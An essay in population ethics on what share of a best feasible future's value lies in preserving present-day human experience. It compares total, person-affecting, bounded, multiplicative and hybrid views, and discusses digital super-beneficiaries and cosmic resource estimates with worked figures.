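# Does preserving present-day human experience make up a large part of the value of a good future?

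## What is being asked, and what would count as a large share?

The long-run future could be very large and very good. This report asks how much of its value would lie in present-day human experience if it went as well as it could. Present-day human experience means the conscious lives of people alive now, or experiences of the same kind, whether continued, uploaded, stored or re-created in simulation. The question belongs to axiology, the theory of which outcomes are better than others, and in particular to population ethics, which compares outcomes that contain different people or different numbers of people. An answer would not settle what anyone ought to do, because people now alive may have strong claims on one another even if they account for a tiny share of the future's value.

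Suppose that a billion years from now a civilisation of digital minds fills thousands of galaxies. They are far happier than any human has ever been, and none of them suffers. They descend from human technology, but no one alive today is among them. They have no bodies, childhoods, friendships or grief, and most of what they feel has no name in any human language. Is this future missing much of the value it could have had, or almost none?

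Each answer has a respectable argument behind it. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, reviews the reasons philosophers give for regretting human extinction. Some are based on the enormous number of flourishing lives that a long future could hold, and by that standard the digital civilisation has lost almost nothing. Others are based on conserving valuable things that already exist, including humanity, and by that standard something of value has been lost, however happy the digital civilisation is.

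Mogensen also describes a future that differs from this one in one important respect. No human organisms remain, but many billions of minds descended from scans of human beings run on computers. Each has a psychology and a virtual body much like those of people today. Many would judge this outcome very different in value from extinction as they usually picture it. If they are right, the survival of a biological species is not quite what matters, and we need to say what does.

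### What might be preserved, and how

Preserving present-day human experience could mean preserving particular people, particular experiences, or the human kind of experience. One of these can be preserved without another. A woman alive today might live for a million years and change past recognition, so that she has perhaps survived but her life is no longer of a human kind. A perfect re-run of her wedding day, long after her death, might preserve the experience without preserving her. Ordinary births continue the human kind of experience without preserving any of the people who had it before.

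Which of these seems worth preserving depends on why one cares. People who want to conserve what exists will, as Mogensen notes, naturally look for mental and physical similarity to people now alive, and will count radically alien descendants as outsiders. Someone who cares instead about the quality of the values that govern the future can accept descendants however strange, if they became strange for good reasons. That person would want to know the digital civilisation's history before judging it.

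There are four ways in which preservation might happen:

- Continued biological life. People now alive live on with the help of medicine, or human beings go on having children.
- Emulation. A computer runs a model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its thinking. Philosophers dispute whether the emulated mind is the same person.
- Storage without running. A record of a brain, complete enough to run, stays intact but idle.
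- Re-creation. A later civilisation builds a life or an experience again, from records or from general knowledge of what human lives were like.

Storage differs from the other items on this list because no experience takes place in an idle record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of lending a house to a struggling artist for a year. The loan is good because of the opportunity it gives him, even if he wastes it and paints nothing. An archive of a billion idle minds would be good in much the same way, for the lives it makes possible. Putting a running mind into storage could still be harmful. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay on how hard it is to reach a near-best future, raises the possibility that digital beings die when they stop running and that death is bad in itself.

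### Some terms from the theory of value

A thing has final value if it is good for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is good as a means to something else. Helping a person in need is good because it meets the need, which is perhaps good because it brings pleasure. These explanations must eventually end at something good for its own sake. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, only the thing at the end of such a chain contributes to the value in the world. A share of the future's value is therefore a share of its final value. People now alive might be essential as the founders of a good civilisation and still make up almost none of its final value.

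The philosopher G. E. Moore proposed testing whether something has final value, or value for its own sake, by imagining it existing in complete isolation and asking whether its existence would be good. The test suits pleasure better than historical objects. Shelly Kagan has suggested that the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation may be good for its own sake. That value could come only from the pen's history, which a perfect replica would not share. If people or humanity have value of this sort, the isolation test will miss it, and so will any account of the future that records only how its experiences feel.

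A type is a kind of experience, and a token is one occurrence of it. The taste of a ripe pear is a type, and each person who bites into a pear has a token of it. Philosophers disagree about whether value attaches to abstract kinds or to concrete things such as actual lives. Even if it attaches to concrete things, it is unclear which ones to count. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value*, a research agenda on which minds matter and how, leaves open how to weigh the number of subjects who undergo a token experience against the number of token experiences. It also raises the prospect of digital minds that can merge, in which case there may be no clear answer to how many people there are.

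On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of the wellbeing in it. It doesn't matter whose wellbeing it is, and a new happy life makes the world better in the same way as an equal improvement to an existing life. On this view, people now alive matter only for the wellbeing they contribute.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone. Such views give little or no weight to creating new people, because someone who never exists is not worse off for it. The vast numbers of happy digital minds may therefore do little to improve the future. How things go for people who already exist then matters much more.

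### A scale for the value of futures

Talking about shares of value requires assigning numbers to futures. Moorhouse and MacAskill give extinction the value 0 and a best feasible future the value 1. They define extinction as the human population falling to zero with no morally valuable successor, so the digital civilisation does not score 0 just because it contains no humans. They define a best feasible future as one that humanity would reach at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Futures worse than extinction have negative values.

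Gambles fix the numbers in between. One future is over twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between it and extinction is better than the other future for certain. More generally, as MacAskill (2025) sets out in *Better Futures*, the series to which the essay belongs, one finds the value of a future F by looking for the probability p at which two prospects are equally good:

- F for certain;
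- a best feasible future with probability p, and extinction otherwise.

The value of F is then p. Someone who thinks the digital civilisation is exactly as good as a 95% chance of a best feasible future values it at 0.95, and so thinks it has lost a twentieth of the possible value. Someone who thinks it is as good as a 20% chance values it at 0.2.

A future with at least half the value of a best feasible one is "mostly-great", and a future with at least 90% of that value is a "eutopia", or near-best future. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat a move from 0.1 to 0.2 on this scale as worth exactly as much as a move from 0.45 to 0.55, even though only the second crosses the mostly-great threshold.

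The gambles are used to measure how good outcomes are and are not meant to guide action. Someone can think a gamble is better, in the sense of hoping for it, and still think it would be wrong to choose it, for instance because it imposes a great risk on other people. The method works only for moral views that can rank any two prospects and whose rankings satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory. MacAskill grants that a reasonable view might not meet this condition because it treats some pairs of outcomes as incomparable. Some person-affecting views may do this, and on those views the share may have no numerical value.

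A score also depends on the moral view, because the best future differs from one view to another. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure and pain matter, may put the digital civilisation at the top of the scale. A conservationist will compare it with a future in which humanity flourishes, and may score it far lower.

### Two meanings of "share"

If a best feasible future contains some preservation along with everything else that makes it good, we can ask what the preservation would be worth if nothing else of value existed, or how much value the future would lose without it. People tend to assume that these questions have the same answer, which is true if value simply adds up. For example, if preservation contributes 0.3 and everything else contributes 0.7, then preservation alone is worth 0.3, and removing it reduces the future's value by 0.3.

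Suppose the value of a future is the product of two factors, each running from 0 to 1: how happy its inhabitants are, and how far their experience is of a human kind. The best future scores 1 × 1 = 1. Without human-like experience, the value is 1 × 0 = 0, which is the verdict on the digital civilisation. Without happiness, it is also 0. Removing either factor therefore loses all the value, even though neither is worth anything alone. MacAskill pictures the two-factor case as a rectangle whose area is the value of the future. We can't say how much of that value is due to one factor, just as we can't say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

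The opposite can also happen. Suppose that a future's value equals the value of its human-like lives or of its other lives, whichever is greater, and that each would reach 1 on its own. Preservation alone would then be worth 1, but its absence would not reduce the future's value.

| How value combines | Preservation alone | Everything else alone | Lost without preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (0.3 + 0.7) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
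| Product (1 × 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Greater of the two (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Value theorists have long taken seriously the idea that a whole can be worth more than the sum of its parts, so the product is less contrived than it may look. Moore called this idea the principle of organic unities. His example was the consciousness of a beautiful object, which he thought had great value, although the consciousness and the object have little or none on their own. Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly suggest that the value of the future as a whole may be the product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, so that a world of happy and free clones could fall far short of the ideal. One low score can then greatly reduce the product. MacAskill gives the example of six factors at 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which average 0.78 but multiply to 0.021. Raising the 0.03 to 1 would increase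 the product to about 0.71.

None of this shows that human-like experience is one of the factors. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer the product as a toy model, and their list does not include human likeness. Anyone who thinks its absence would ruin the future has to argue that it belongs on the list and defend an estimate of how low its score would fall. If the digital minds scored 0.8 for human likeness rather than 0, the future would lose a fifth of its value.

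Even where value adds up, one way to get the sum wrong is to count the same good twice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a whole made of three independent goods worth 10, 20 and 30. The whole should be worth 60, but if one also counts each pair of goods as a further part with its own value, the total becomes 180. Someone who counts a preserved person, each of that person's experiences, and the survival of humanity as parts of the future's value risks the same error unless these are separate goods.

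The other mistake is to ignore what else could be done with the matter and energy that preservation uses. Preservation's share of resources can differ greatly from its share of value. A civilisation that gave up preservation and left those resources idle would lose everything preservation contributed, but on the total view it would lose nothing if it used them for other lives that were just as good. The fair comparison is therefore usually with the best future that lacks preservation, rather than with an otherwise identical future from which preservation has been removed.

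The thresholds give "large" a workable meaning. If the best future without preservation scores below 0.9, it is no longer near-best, so preservation matters to anyone aiming for a near-best future. If it scores below 0.5, more than half of the achievable value is lost, which is large by any ordinary standard. A small share can still be an enormous amount. On the total view, a thousandth of the value of a civilisation that fills thousands of galaxies could far exceed the wellbeing of everyone who has lived so far.

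## How large is the share if value adds up, and if it has a ceiling?

On the total view, preservation's share of the future's value depends on the fraction of all usable resources it takes up and how efficiently it turns them into wellbeing compared with everything else. When the fraction is small, the share is roughly the product of the two. If preservation uses a millionth of the resources and is half as efficient as the rest of the civilisation, it accounts for about half a millionth of the value.

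### How many lives could space support?

The best-known estimate of what those resources could support comes from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Bostrom argued that while space remains unsettled, stars burn fuel that could have sustained happy lives. He counted about 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. A computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and he assumed that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁷ or fewer. The supercluster could therefore run about 10³⁸ human minds at a time, and each century of delay would forfeit about 10³⁸ century-long lives. His estimate for biological humans, which doesn't rely on computers hosting minds, is 10²³, assuming 10¹⁰ around an average star.

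Roughly 10¹⁰ people are alive today. If they lived as long and as well as everyone else in such a future, they would account for one part in 10¹³ of its value on the biological estimate, and one part in 10²⁸ on the other.

That result is about particular people. We can infer much less from it about the human kind of experience, because every life in Bostrom's estimate is a human life. Even for the simulated lives, he allows enough computing power to make their experiences indistinguishable from typical human experiences today. Almost all the experience in a supercluster full of such minds would be of the present-day human kind. Anyone who thinks this kind of experience would make up a small share of the best future also needs to claim that other minds would make better use of the same resources.

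Bostrom's argument mainly assumes that the lives are worth living, that one person's welfare doesn't count for less because many others are also happy, and that future welfare doesn't count for less because it comes later. He thinks the last two assumptions can be relaxed. For example, diversity may be part of what makes a future good, and each extra life may add less diversity than the one before. His conclusion still holds as long as some significant part of the good keeps growing with the number of lives.

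An estimate of shares must also count the part of value that stops growing. If a quarter of the best future's value came from diversity, and that diversity required human-like experience, losing human-like experience could remove up to a quarter of the value, however many other happy minds there were.

### Dividing up the reachable universe

The Virgo Supercluster is a small part of what a civilisation could reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that we could still affect about 20 billion galaxies. The expansion of space is carrying the others away too fast for anything leaving Earth now to reach them, even at the speed of light.

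If a best feasible future uses all 20 billion galaxies, and each is equally valuable per unit of resources, one galaxy accounts for 1 ÷ (2 × 10¹⁰), or 5 × 10⁻¹¹, of the total value. If a galaxy has 10¹¹ stars, one star system accounts for 5 × 10⁻²². Moorhouse and MacAskill do the same division and find that an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the available value.

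One galaxy's share would still be very small even if the estimated number of galaxies were well off. Ord shows that craft averaging a tenth of the speed of light would reach a tenth as far as light does, and so about a thousandth of the volume. That leaves 20 million galaxies and raises one galaxy's share to 5 × 10⁻⁸. His limits also depend on the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating, and would need to be recalculated if that model is wrong.

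These sums don't specify who lives in the galaxies. With 20 billion galaxies and 10 billion people, everyone alive today could have two. Bostrom considers the possibility that some present people survive long enough to use astronomical resources, expanding their minds and living for perhaps billions of subjective years. Extra money does little for people who are already rich, but he sees no clear reason why the same must be true of longer life and greater mental powers. If wellbeing kept rising in proportion to resources, then on the total view it would be equally good to give the galaxies to existing people or to fill them with new ones. Existing people could then account for the entire value of the future. But they would have become very unlike present-day humans, so their survival would preserve little of today's human experience.

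### Minds that get more from the same resources

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that other minds would probably make better use of a galaxy than minds like ours. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving wellbeing from resources. The term is a more neutral name for Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imagined creature that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to demand that everyone be sacrificed to it.

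Shulman and Bostrom describe nine routes by which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. Three of them are open to minds that are human in every respect except that they run on computers:

- Reproduction. Anyone with spare hardware can copy a digital mind at once, as a fully formed adult.
- Cost of living. The energy that keeps one human alive for a month might keep ten digital minds running for a year, which is 120 times as much life.
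- Speed. Computer hardware is so much faster than neurons that a digital mind might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year.

An emulation of someone alive today could benefit from all three, so they are reasons to move human-like experience from bodies to computers. They don't reduce the share of value that comes from such experience.

The remaining six involve departures from the human kind of mind, and two of them concern pleasure. Hunger, boredom and tolerance limit human enjoyment. An engineered mind could do without these limits and spend nearly all its time in states that people reach only briefly. It might also reach pleasures more intense than any human brain can produce. Shulman and Bostrom give an evolutionary reason for thinking that such pleasures are possible. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or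 mating affects those chances nearly as much per second. Natural selection would therefore have tended to make the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, but an engineer could make the pleasures just as intense.

Two more routes apply if wellbeing consists in getting what one wants. A digital mind could have preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist, or preferences stronger than any human's. The eighth route applies if knowledge, friendship and achievement are good in themselves, because digital minds could have more of each than humans.

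The ninth is the size of the mind. Larger minds take more resources to run and presumably can have more wellbeing. If wellbeing grows more slowly than resource use, the most efficient choice is a vast number of tiny minds, and if it grows faster, a few giant ones. Human-sized minds would be best only if the relationship happened to change near the human scale, which would be a suspicious coincidence. Even at the right size, our brains might not have the right structure. Much of the cortex processes detailed visual information, yet blind people seem no less aware than sighted people.

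Some of these routes are shakier than others. Shulman and Bostrom call off-the-scale pleasure the more speculative possibility. Comparing the strength of preferences across minds requires a common scale, and there is no agreed way to construct one. Many people will also deny that satisfying a wish about fourteen stars makes anyone's life go better. But the conclusion holds if just one of the nine routes away from the human kind of mind works on whichever theory of wellbeing is true, and each of the main theories has at least one candidate.

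On the total view, if some other design yields even 1% more wellbeing per unit of resources than human-like experience does, the ideal future contains no human-like experience. Filling the universe with human-like lives instead would lose little, since it would still achieve about 99% of the ideal future's value. If the other design is a thousand times as efficient, the ideal future still contains no human-like experience, but a universe filled with human-like lives would achieve only 0.1% of its value.

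Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the gap to be large. They think value per unit of resources probably has a fat-tailed distribution, like wealth or scientific citations, in which a few cases far exceed the rest. They point out that the best human experiences seem far better than most others. In one preliminary survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey is weak evidence about minds nobody has built, because it compares moments in human lives. Nobody has measured how much wellbeing different kinds of mind would get from the same energy.

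All of this assumes that digital minds can have experiences, as Shulman and Bostrom explicitly do. The forum post *Good v. Optimal Futures* illustrates how much this assumption matters. On Bostrom's estimates, a one-in-a-trillion chance of a future full of simulated minds has a higher expected value than a certain future full of biological humans. Someone who thinks simulated minds have no value will regard the first future as a total loss. For that person, the best feasible future consists of living organisms, and human-like lives could well make up a large part of it.

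### Putting a ceiling on value

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live at a time, on Earth or beyond it, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings hardly suffer. On a linear view, where achievable value grows in proportion to resources, this future is worth almost nothing compared with the best one, because it occupies only one star system. On this view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would be vastly better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

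Many people find that hard to believe, and it is one reason for thinking that value might have a ceiling. Suppose that n is the number of star systems' worth of good human lives in a future, and that the future's value is

v(n) = 1 − exp(−n/k).

The value rises towards 1 as n grows but never exceeds it. The constant k determines how many systems it takes to bring the value most of the way to 1. The table shows the results for three values of k, rescaled so that a future with good lives in all 2 × 10²¹ reachable systems scores 1.

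| k, in star systems | Value of one system alone | Loss if one system is removed from a full universe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | practically 0 |
| 10²¹ | 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ | 1.6 × 10⁻²² |

If k is one system, a single solar system of happy humans is a mostly-great future. But if that system is one of 2 × 10²¹, removing it makes no difference, because the others have already brought the total to the ceiling. A low ceiling can make human-like lives sufficient for a mostly-great future but not necessary, since any other good lives would do as well.

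The result in the first column depends almost entirely on k, and it is hard to see how to choose k without settling the question in advance. Setting k at one system of human lives assumes that such a system provides most of the value any future could have. If a system of super-beneficiaries holds a thousand times as much wellbeing, and one such system is needed to reach 63% of the ceiling, then k is 1,000 human systems and the share for common-sense utopia falls back to about 0.001. With k at 10²¹, the ceiling is so high that one system's share is within a factor of about three of the 5 × 10⁻²² it has on the linear view.

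Moorhouse and MacAskill think that most views with a ceiling either behave like linear views or imply that tiny amounts of bad would remove most of the future's value. They first argue that the ceiling most naturally applies to the value of the whole universe, which is probably far larger than the part we can observe and may contain a vast number of other civilisations. Anything humanity does adds only a minute amount to that total. A short enough piece of a smooth curve is nearly straight, so over the range that humanity can affect, value would be nearly proportional to resources.

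Whether this works depends on the curve. A piece of a curve looks straight only if it is short compared with the distance over which the curve bends. Suppose that aliens have already supplied N systems' worth of good lives, where N far exceeds anything humanity could add. If humanity adds n more, its contribution on the curve n/(n + k) is almost exactly proportional to n, as Moorhouse and MacAskill say. On the exponential curve, humanity adds exp(−N/k) × (1 − exp(−n/k)). The aliens' lives shrink the value of everything we might add by the same factor, so with k at one system, the first system of human lives still supplies 63% of all that humanity could ever contribute. Even where the argument works, humanity's whole contribution would be so close to zero that its extinction would make no noticeable difference to the value of the universe.

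Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove a related result for two families of views that also limit how much population size matters. Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by average wellbeing. On variable-value views, extra lives add value, but less and less of it as the population grows. When the background population (everyone who exists regardless of what we choose) is large enough, both kinds of view rank our options as if each new life added its wellbeing minus the background average to a total.

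Tarsney and Thomas give an example with 10¹⁰ present people and 10¹⁷ possible future people, who would each have a wellbeing of 2. They compare the value of adding the future people with the value of raising present people's wellbeing from 1 to 1.5. On average utilitarianism with no background population, adding the future people is worth only about twice as much. With a background population of 10¹³ at an average wellbeing of zero, it is worth about 4,000 times as much. With one of 10²⁰, it is worth about 40 million times as much, which is almost exactly the ratio on the additive view. The smaller background population is a cautious estimate of past mammals alone, heavily discounted for their small brains and short lives.

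The same result can count against preserving humans. If a new life counts only for its wellbeing above the background average, adding a happy human life makes things worse whenever that average is higher than the person's own wellbeing. This could happen if most of the background population belongs to flourishing alien civilisations, a possibility that Tarsney and Thomas leave open. It would also happen if a huge population of super-beneficiaries were going to exist anyway and the only choice were whether to add some humans.

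One can avoid this by evaluating only the part of the universe that one's choices could affect, which excludes past animals and distant aliens. Tarsney and Thomas object that two people who hold this restricted view and agree on all the facts can still work against each other, because their choices affect different regions of space and time. The restriction also would not exclude a population of super-beneficiaries that already exists within our reach.

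### What suffering does to the sum

The ceiling could instead apply to the difference that humanity makes, whatever happens elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that such views have serious defects. For instance, these views can imply that one gamble is better than another even though the second offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of goodness. But these are the views on which common-sense utopia can score well, so it matters how they treat bad things.

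A view of this kind might apply the curve to goods and bads separately, then subtract the bads from the goods. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this the more natural method. Suppose k is one system for both, and a civilisation fills the reachable universe with good lives except for one system of bad ones. The goods contribute almost exactly 1, the bads subtract 0.63, and the future scores 0.37. One bad part in 2 × 10²¹ is enough to stop the future being mostly-great. If bads weigh more heavily than goods, or have no ceiling, an even smaller share is enough.

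Real human lives contain a good deal of suffering, and on this view, whether the good in them outweighs it depends on what else exists. Suppose one system of preserved human lives has a full system's worth of good in it and a tenth as much suffering. On its own, the system scores 0.63 for the good and loses about 0.10 for the suffering, which leaves 0.54, more than half the value of a great future. If the universe already has good lives everywhere else, the system's good adds nothing because the total is already at the ceiling, but its suffering still subtracts about 0.10, a tenth of the future's value.

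The calculation treats each episode of suffering as a separate bad. One could instead subtract the suffering in each life from the good in it, so that a good life with some misery counts as a good life. Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples of bads are lives of suffering, which fits this approach. Counting this way reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because some people alive today have lives that are bad overall, and a faithful re-creation of everyone would include theirs.

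Subtracting all the bads from all the goods before applying the curve, called joint aggregation, avoids the problem. The preserved system then scores 0.59 alone and does not lower the value of a full universe. But joint aggregation also has a strange result. A future with a million galaxies of good and a million galaxies of equally weighty bad nets out to zero, the value of extinction, yet adding one common-sense utopia around one star makes it mostly-great. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this a serious objection to such views.

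Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate how much someone unsure which of these views is right might expect from common-sense utopia. In their example, it is worth 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on each of two bounded ones. With equal confidence in all three, the average is about 0.53, just enough to be mostly-great. They don't endorse that average, because calculating it this way means treating the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on every view. On the methods of comparison they find more plausible, the gap counts for more on the unbounded view, so the average would be lower.

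### When value is a product

A ceiling makes it easier for one part of the future to be enough. Multiplying factors together, as in Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model, makes it harder. Their example has five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average score on a factor is 0.5, but the average value of a future is about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile has a value of 0.034, about 7% of the value of one at the 99.9th percentile (0.48).

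The numbers depend on the factors varying independently and evenly. But a civilisation wise enough to get one thing right might get several right, which would make very low products less common.

If human-like experience were one of the factors, the resources needed to preserve it would depend on what that factor measures. Suppose it measures the *proportion* of all experience that is human-like. A civilisation in which 0.01% of experience was human-like would score 0.0001 on that factor and lose at least 99.99% of the achievable value. Preservation would then be essential, and it would take nearly all resources. Suppose instead that the factor measures whether humanity continues and flourishes *somewhere*. Human-like experience would still be a condition of a good future, but one thriving star system might be enough for a full score, leaving nearly all resources for other uses.

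### What a small slice would cost

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing resources:

- (A) Humans get 100%.
- (B) Super-beneficiaries get 100%.
- (C) Super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

A total utilitarian should regard C as about 99.99% as good as B. From an ordinary human perspective, they suggest, C may also be "90+%" as desirable as A. The first figure follows from the split, and slightly understates C if the human share has any value. The second is a judgement about how much people could want, and the amounts involved help explain it. One ten-thousandth of 20 billion galaxies is 2 million galaxies, or about 20 million stars for each of 10 billion people.

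The judgement depends on people having limited use for more resources. If wellbeing rises in proportion to resources, as Bostrom thought it might for people with greatly expanded minds, then C gives humans one ten-thousandth of what they would get from A. The compromise looks generous for those who want to go on living roughly human lives, but much worse for those who want to become super-beneficiaries themselves.

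Far less than 0.01% of resources might be enough for human-like lives. Ord's work on delay lets us compare setting resources aside with leaving Earth a little later, because the reachable universe shrinks by about one part in 5 billion each year.

| Set aside for human life | Share of all resources | Delay in departure with the same cost |
|---|---|---|
| One star system | 5 × 10⁻²² | less than a ten-thousandth of a second |
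| One galaxy | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | about three months |
| 2 million galaxies | 10⁻⁴ | about 500,000 years |

Ord says that waiting millions of years before setting out may matter little, proportionally, if it makes a civilisation even slightly safer or better. By the same standard, keeping a whole galaxy for human life is a trivial loss.

Still, the total view on its own gives no reason to accept even a trivial loss. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that on a simple utilitarian view, once super-beneficiaries exist and humans are no longer useful to them, all resources should go to the super-beneficiaries and humanity should be left to perish. The philosopher Derek Shiller's argument for replacing humanity with better-off artificial beings reaches a similar conclusion. Shulman and Bostrom's reasons for supporting C come from outside the total view. C hedges against moral error, respects differences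 in people's values, and gives different parties something they can agree on.

For someone who is 99% confident in the total view and gives the remaining 1% to a view on which the loss of humanity would halve the future's value, keeping one galaxy for humans has an expected loss of about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ and an expected gain of 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005, which is a hundred million times as large. This comparison puts both views on the same scale, and Moorhouse and MacAskill's worry about averaging applies here too. But even if the total view's stakes counted for a million times more, the gain would still be about a hundred times the loss. This assumes that one galaxy is enough to secure what matters on the second view. If what matters is the proportion of experience that is human-like, one galaxy in 20 billion would achieve almost nothing.

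Shulman and Bostrom think it would be harder to make such an arrangement last. Humans would have to keep their share of resources among digital minds that vastly outnumbered them, thought much faster and could do more with those resources. They raise the possibility of creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement and who design their successors to want the same.

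## Do people who already exist have a stronger claim than people who might exist?

On the total view, new and existing people count equally, but few people think this way in ordinary life. If you walk past a drowning child, you can't make up for it by having an extra child of your own. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up this thought in 1973 when he wrote that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people.

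### From the slogan to a share of nearly 1

The strict argument starts from the person-affecting idea that a better outcome must be better for someone. It adds that existing can't be better for a person than never existing. Together, these premises imply that a new person adds nothing to the value of an outcome, however happy that person is.

Gustafsson and Kosonen apply this to the far future in *Prudential Longtermism*. Almost anything we do today affects who meets whom and when they conceive children, and these effects spread until different people exist. Had we acted differently, the people alive in a thousand years would never have been born, so our actions can't make them better off. The only people we can benefit are those alive now, and perhaps some who will be born very soon.

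Suppose we compare extinction today with a best feasible future that lasts a billion years. On the strict view, the long future is better only to the extent that it is better for people alive today, so their share of its value is close to 1. But this gives human experience no special standing. A billion years of human families would add as little as a billion years of digital minds, because no one alive today would be among them.

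Gustafsson and Kosonen cite Derek Parfit and John Broome among those who accept the second premise. Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz reject it, arguing that existing can be better for someone than not existing. If they are right, a person-affecting view can count every happy future life as good for the person who lives it, and existing people's share of the future's value could become as small as it is on the total view.

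### Three problems for the strict view

On the strict view, it is hard to explain why a wonderful future would be better than an empty one. Suppose everyone alive could be slightly happier by becoming sterile and using up the planet's resources before the last of them died. The strict view counts this as an improvement because it benefits existing people and is worse for no one, even if the alternative was a utopia lasting a million years.

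Parfit's non-identity problem concerns the quality of future lives rather than their number. Suppose a society can conserve its resources or use them up. Using them up makes people alive now a little better off, but people two centuries later have much worse lives than the people who would have lived then under conservation. Their lives are still worth living, and they would not have existed if the society had conserved. So using up the resources is worse for nobody, yet most people think it is the worse choice. The 2017 paper *Zika, contraception and the non-identity problem* applies the problem to public health. A woman who delays pregnancy until a Zika outbreak has passed will probably have a healthier child, but not the same child she would have had during the outbreak.

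A person-affecting view can avoid this result by treating the two future populations as if they were the same people and counting the lower quality of life in one of them as a loss. Existing people then no longer account for nearly all the value. If a large future population will exist whatever we do, its members' quality of life can easily matter more than ours.

The third problem is an asymmetry that many people accept: it is bad to create someone whose life will be nothing but misery, but not good to create someone who will be happy. The strict view can't explain why creating the miserable person is bad. If existing is never better for a person than not existing, it is hard to see how it could be worse.

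If miserable lives count against an outcome while happy new lives count for nothing, an empty future might well be better than a large and mostly happy one. Suppose the future contains 10²⁰ lives and one in a billion is miserable. That makes 10¹¹ miserable lives, about ten for every person alive today, and no number of happy new lives can outweigh them. Pettersson (2013), in *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking*, argues that most ways of making neutrality about new people precise give us moral reasons to prefer an empty future when we choose social policies.

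The best feasible future might contain no miserable lives, in which case existing people's share of its value would still be nearly 1. The asymmetry matters more for realistic futures. Population size would otherwise be irrelevant to their value, but under the asymmetry a larger population is a risk because it could include more miserable lives.

### Giving existing people extra weight

On a hybrid view, we have strong reasons to care about people who already exist and weaker reasons to bring good lives into existence. This explains why an extra baby does not make up for a drowned child, and why a utopia is better than a barren rock. The view doesn't oblige anyone to have children, since people can have a right to decide what happens to their bodies even when a different choice would do more good.

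To see what the hybrid view implies about shares, let E be the number of existing people, F the number of future people, and m the extra weight for existing people. If every life contains the same amount of wellbeing, the share that belongs to existing people is

mE ÷ (mE + F).

If each of the 10¹⁰ existing people counts 1,000 times as much as a future person, together they count as much as 10¹³ future people. If there will be 10²⁰ future people, existing people account for about one ten-millionth of the total value.

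| Weight on existing people | Their share with 10¹⁶ future lives | Their share with 10²⁰ future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.00000001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.00001% |
| 1 million | 50% | 0.01% |
| 10 billion | 99.99% | 50% |

Bostrom has called the smaller population, 10¹⁶, conservative, and his estimates for a settled supercluster are far above 10²⁰. For existing people to have half the value of a future with 10²⁰ lives, each of them would have to count for as much as ten billion future people, which is more than the world's current population. Anyone who finds that too extreme could instead put a ceiling on the value of new lives, but ceilings have problems of their own.

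Who gets the extra weight also changes over time. People alive in a million years will be the existing people then, so by the same reasoning they should give extra weight to one another and none to us. If the weight measured how good the future is, the future's value would depend on when someone assessed it. The weight makes more sense as a measure of what people have reason to do. A father has more reason to save his own daughter than a stranger's, though her life is not worth more. Understood this way, the hybrid view can justify large sacrifices for people now alive without giving them a large share of the future's value.

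### When existing people have a very long future

The discussion so far has assumed that each existing person has one life of ordinary length. Gustafsson and Kosonen consider what follows if some people alive today could live far longer. They define "prudential longtermism" as the claim that our influence on a person's expected wellbeing comes mainly from effects in the far future, which they take to begin 100 years from now. They argue that this claim is true of some people, even if the technologies needed for such long lives will probably never work.

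They begin with medicine that stops ageing. In 2019 Americans aged about 30 had a 0.13% chance of dying within a year. If that risk stayed constant, life expectancy would be 1 ÷ 0.0013, or about 770 years, with 94 of those years falling in the next century and 675 after it. Now take a woman who would otherwise expect to live another 50 years, and let q be the probability that anti-ageing treatment works for her. She has more expected life after the next century than during it if

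675q > 94q + 50(1 − q),

which is true whenever q is above about 8%.

Gustafsson and Kosonen also define a strong version of the claim, which requires a person to expect at least 10,000 times as many years of life after the next century as during it. Anti-ageing treatment could achieve this only if the annual risk of death fell below one in a million. An emulation of the person might last long enough to meet the requirement, provided that it is conscious and the person has reason to care about what happens to it.

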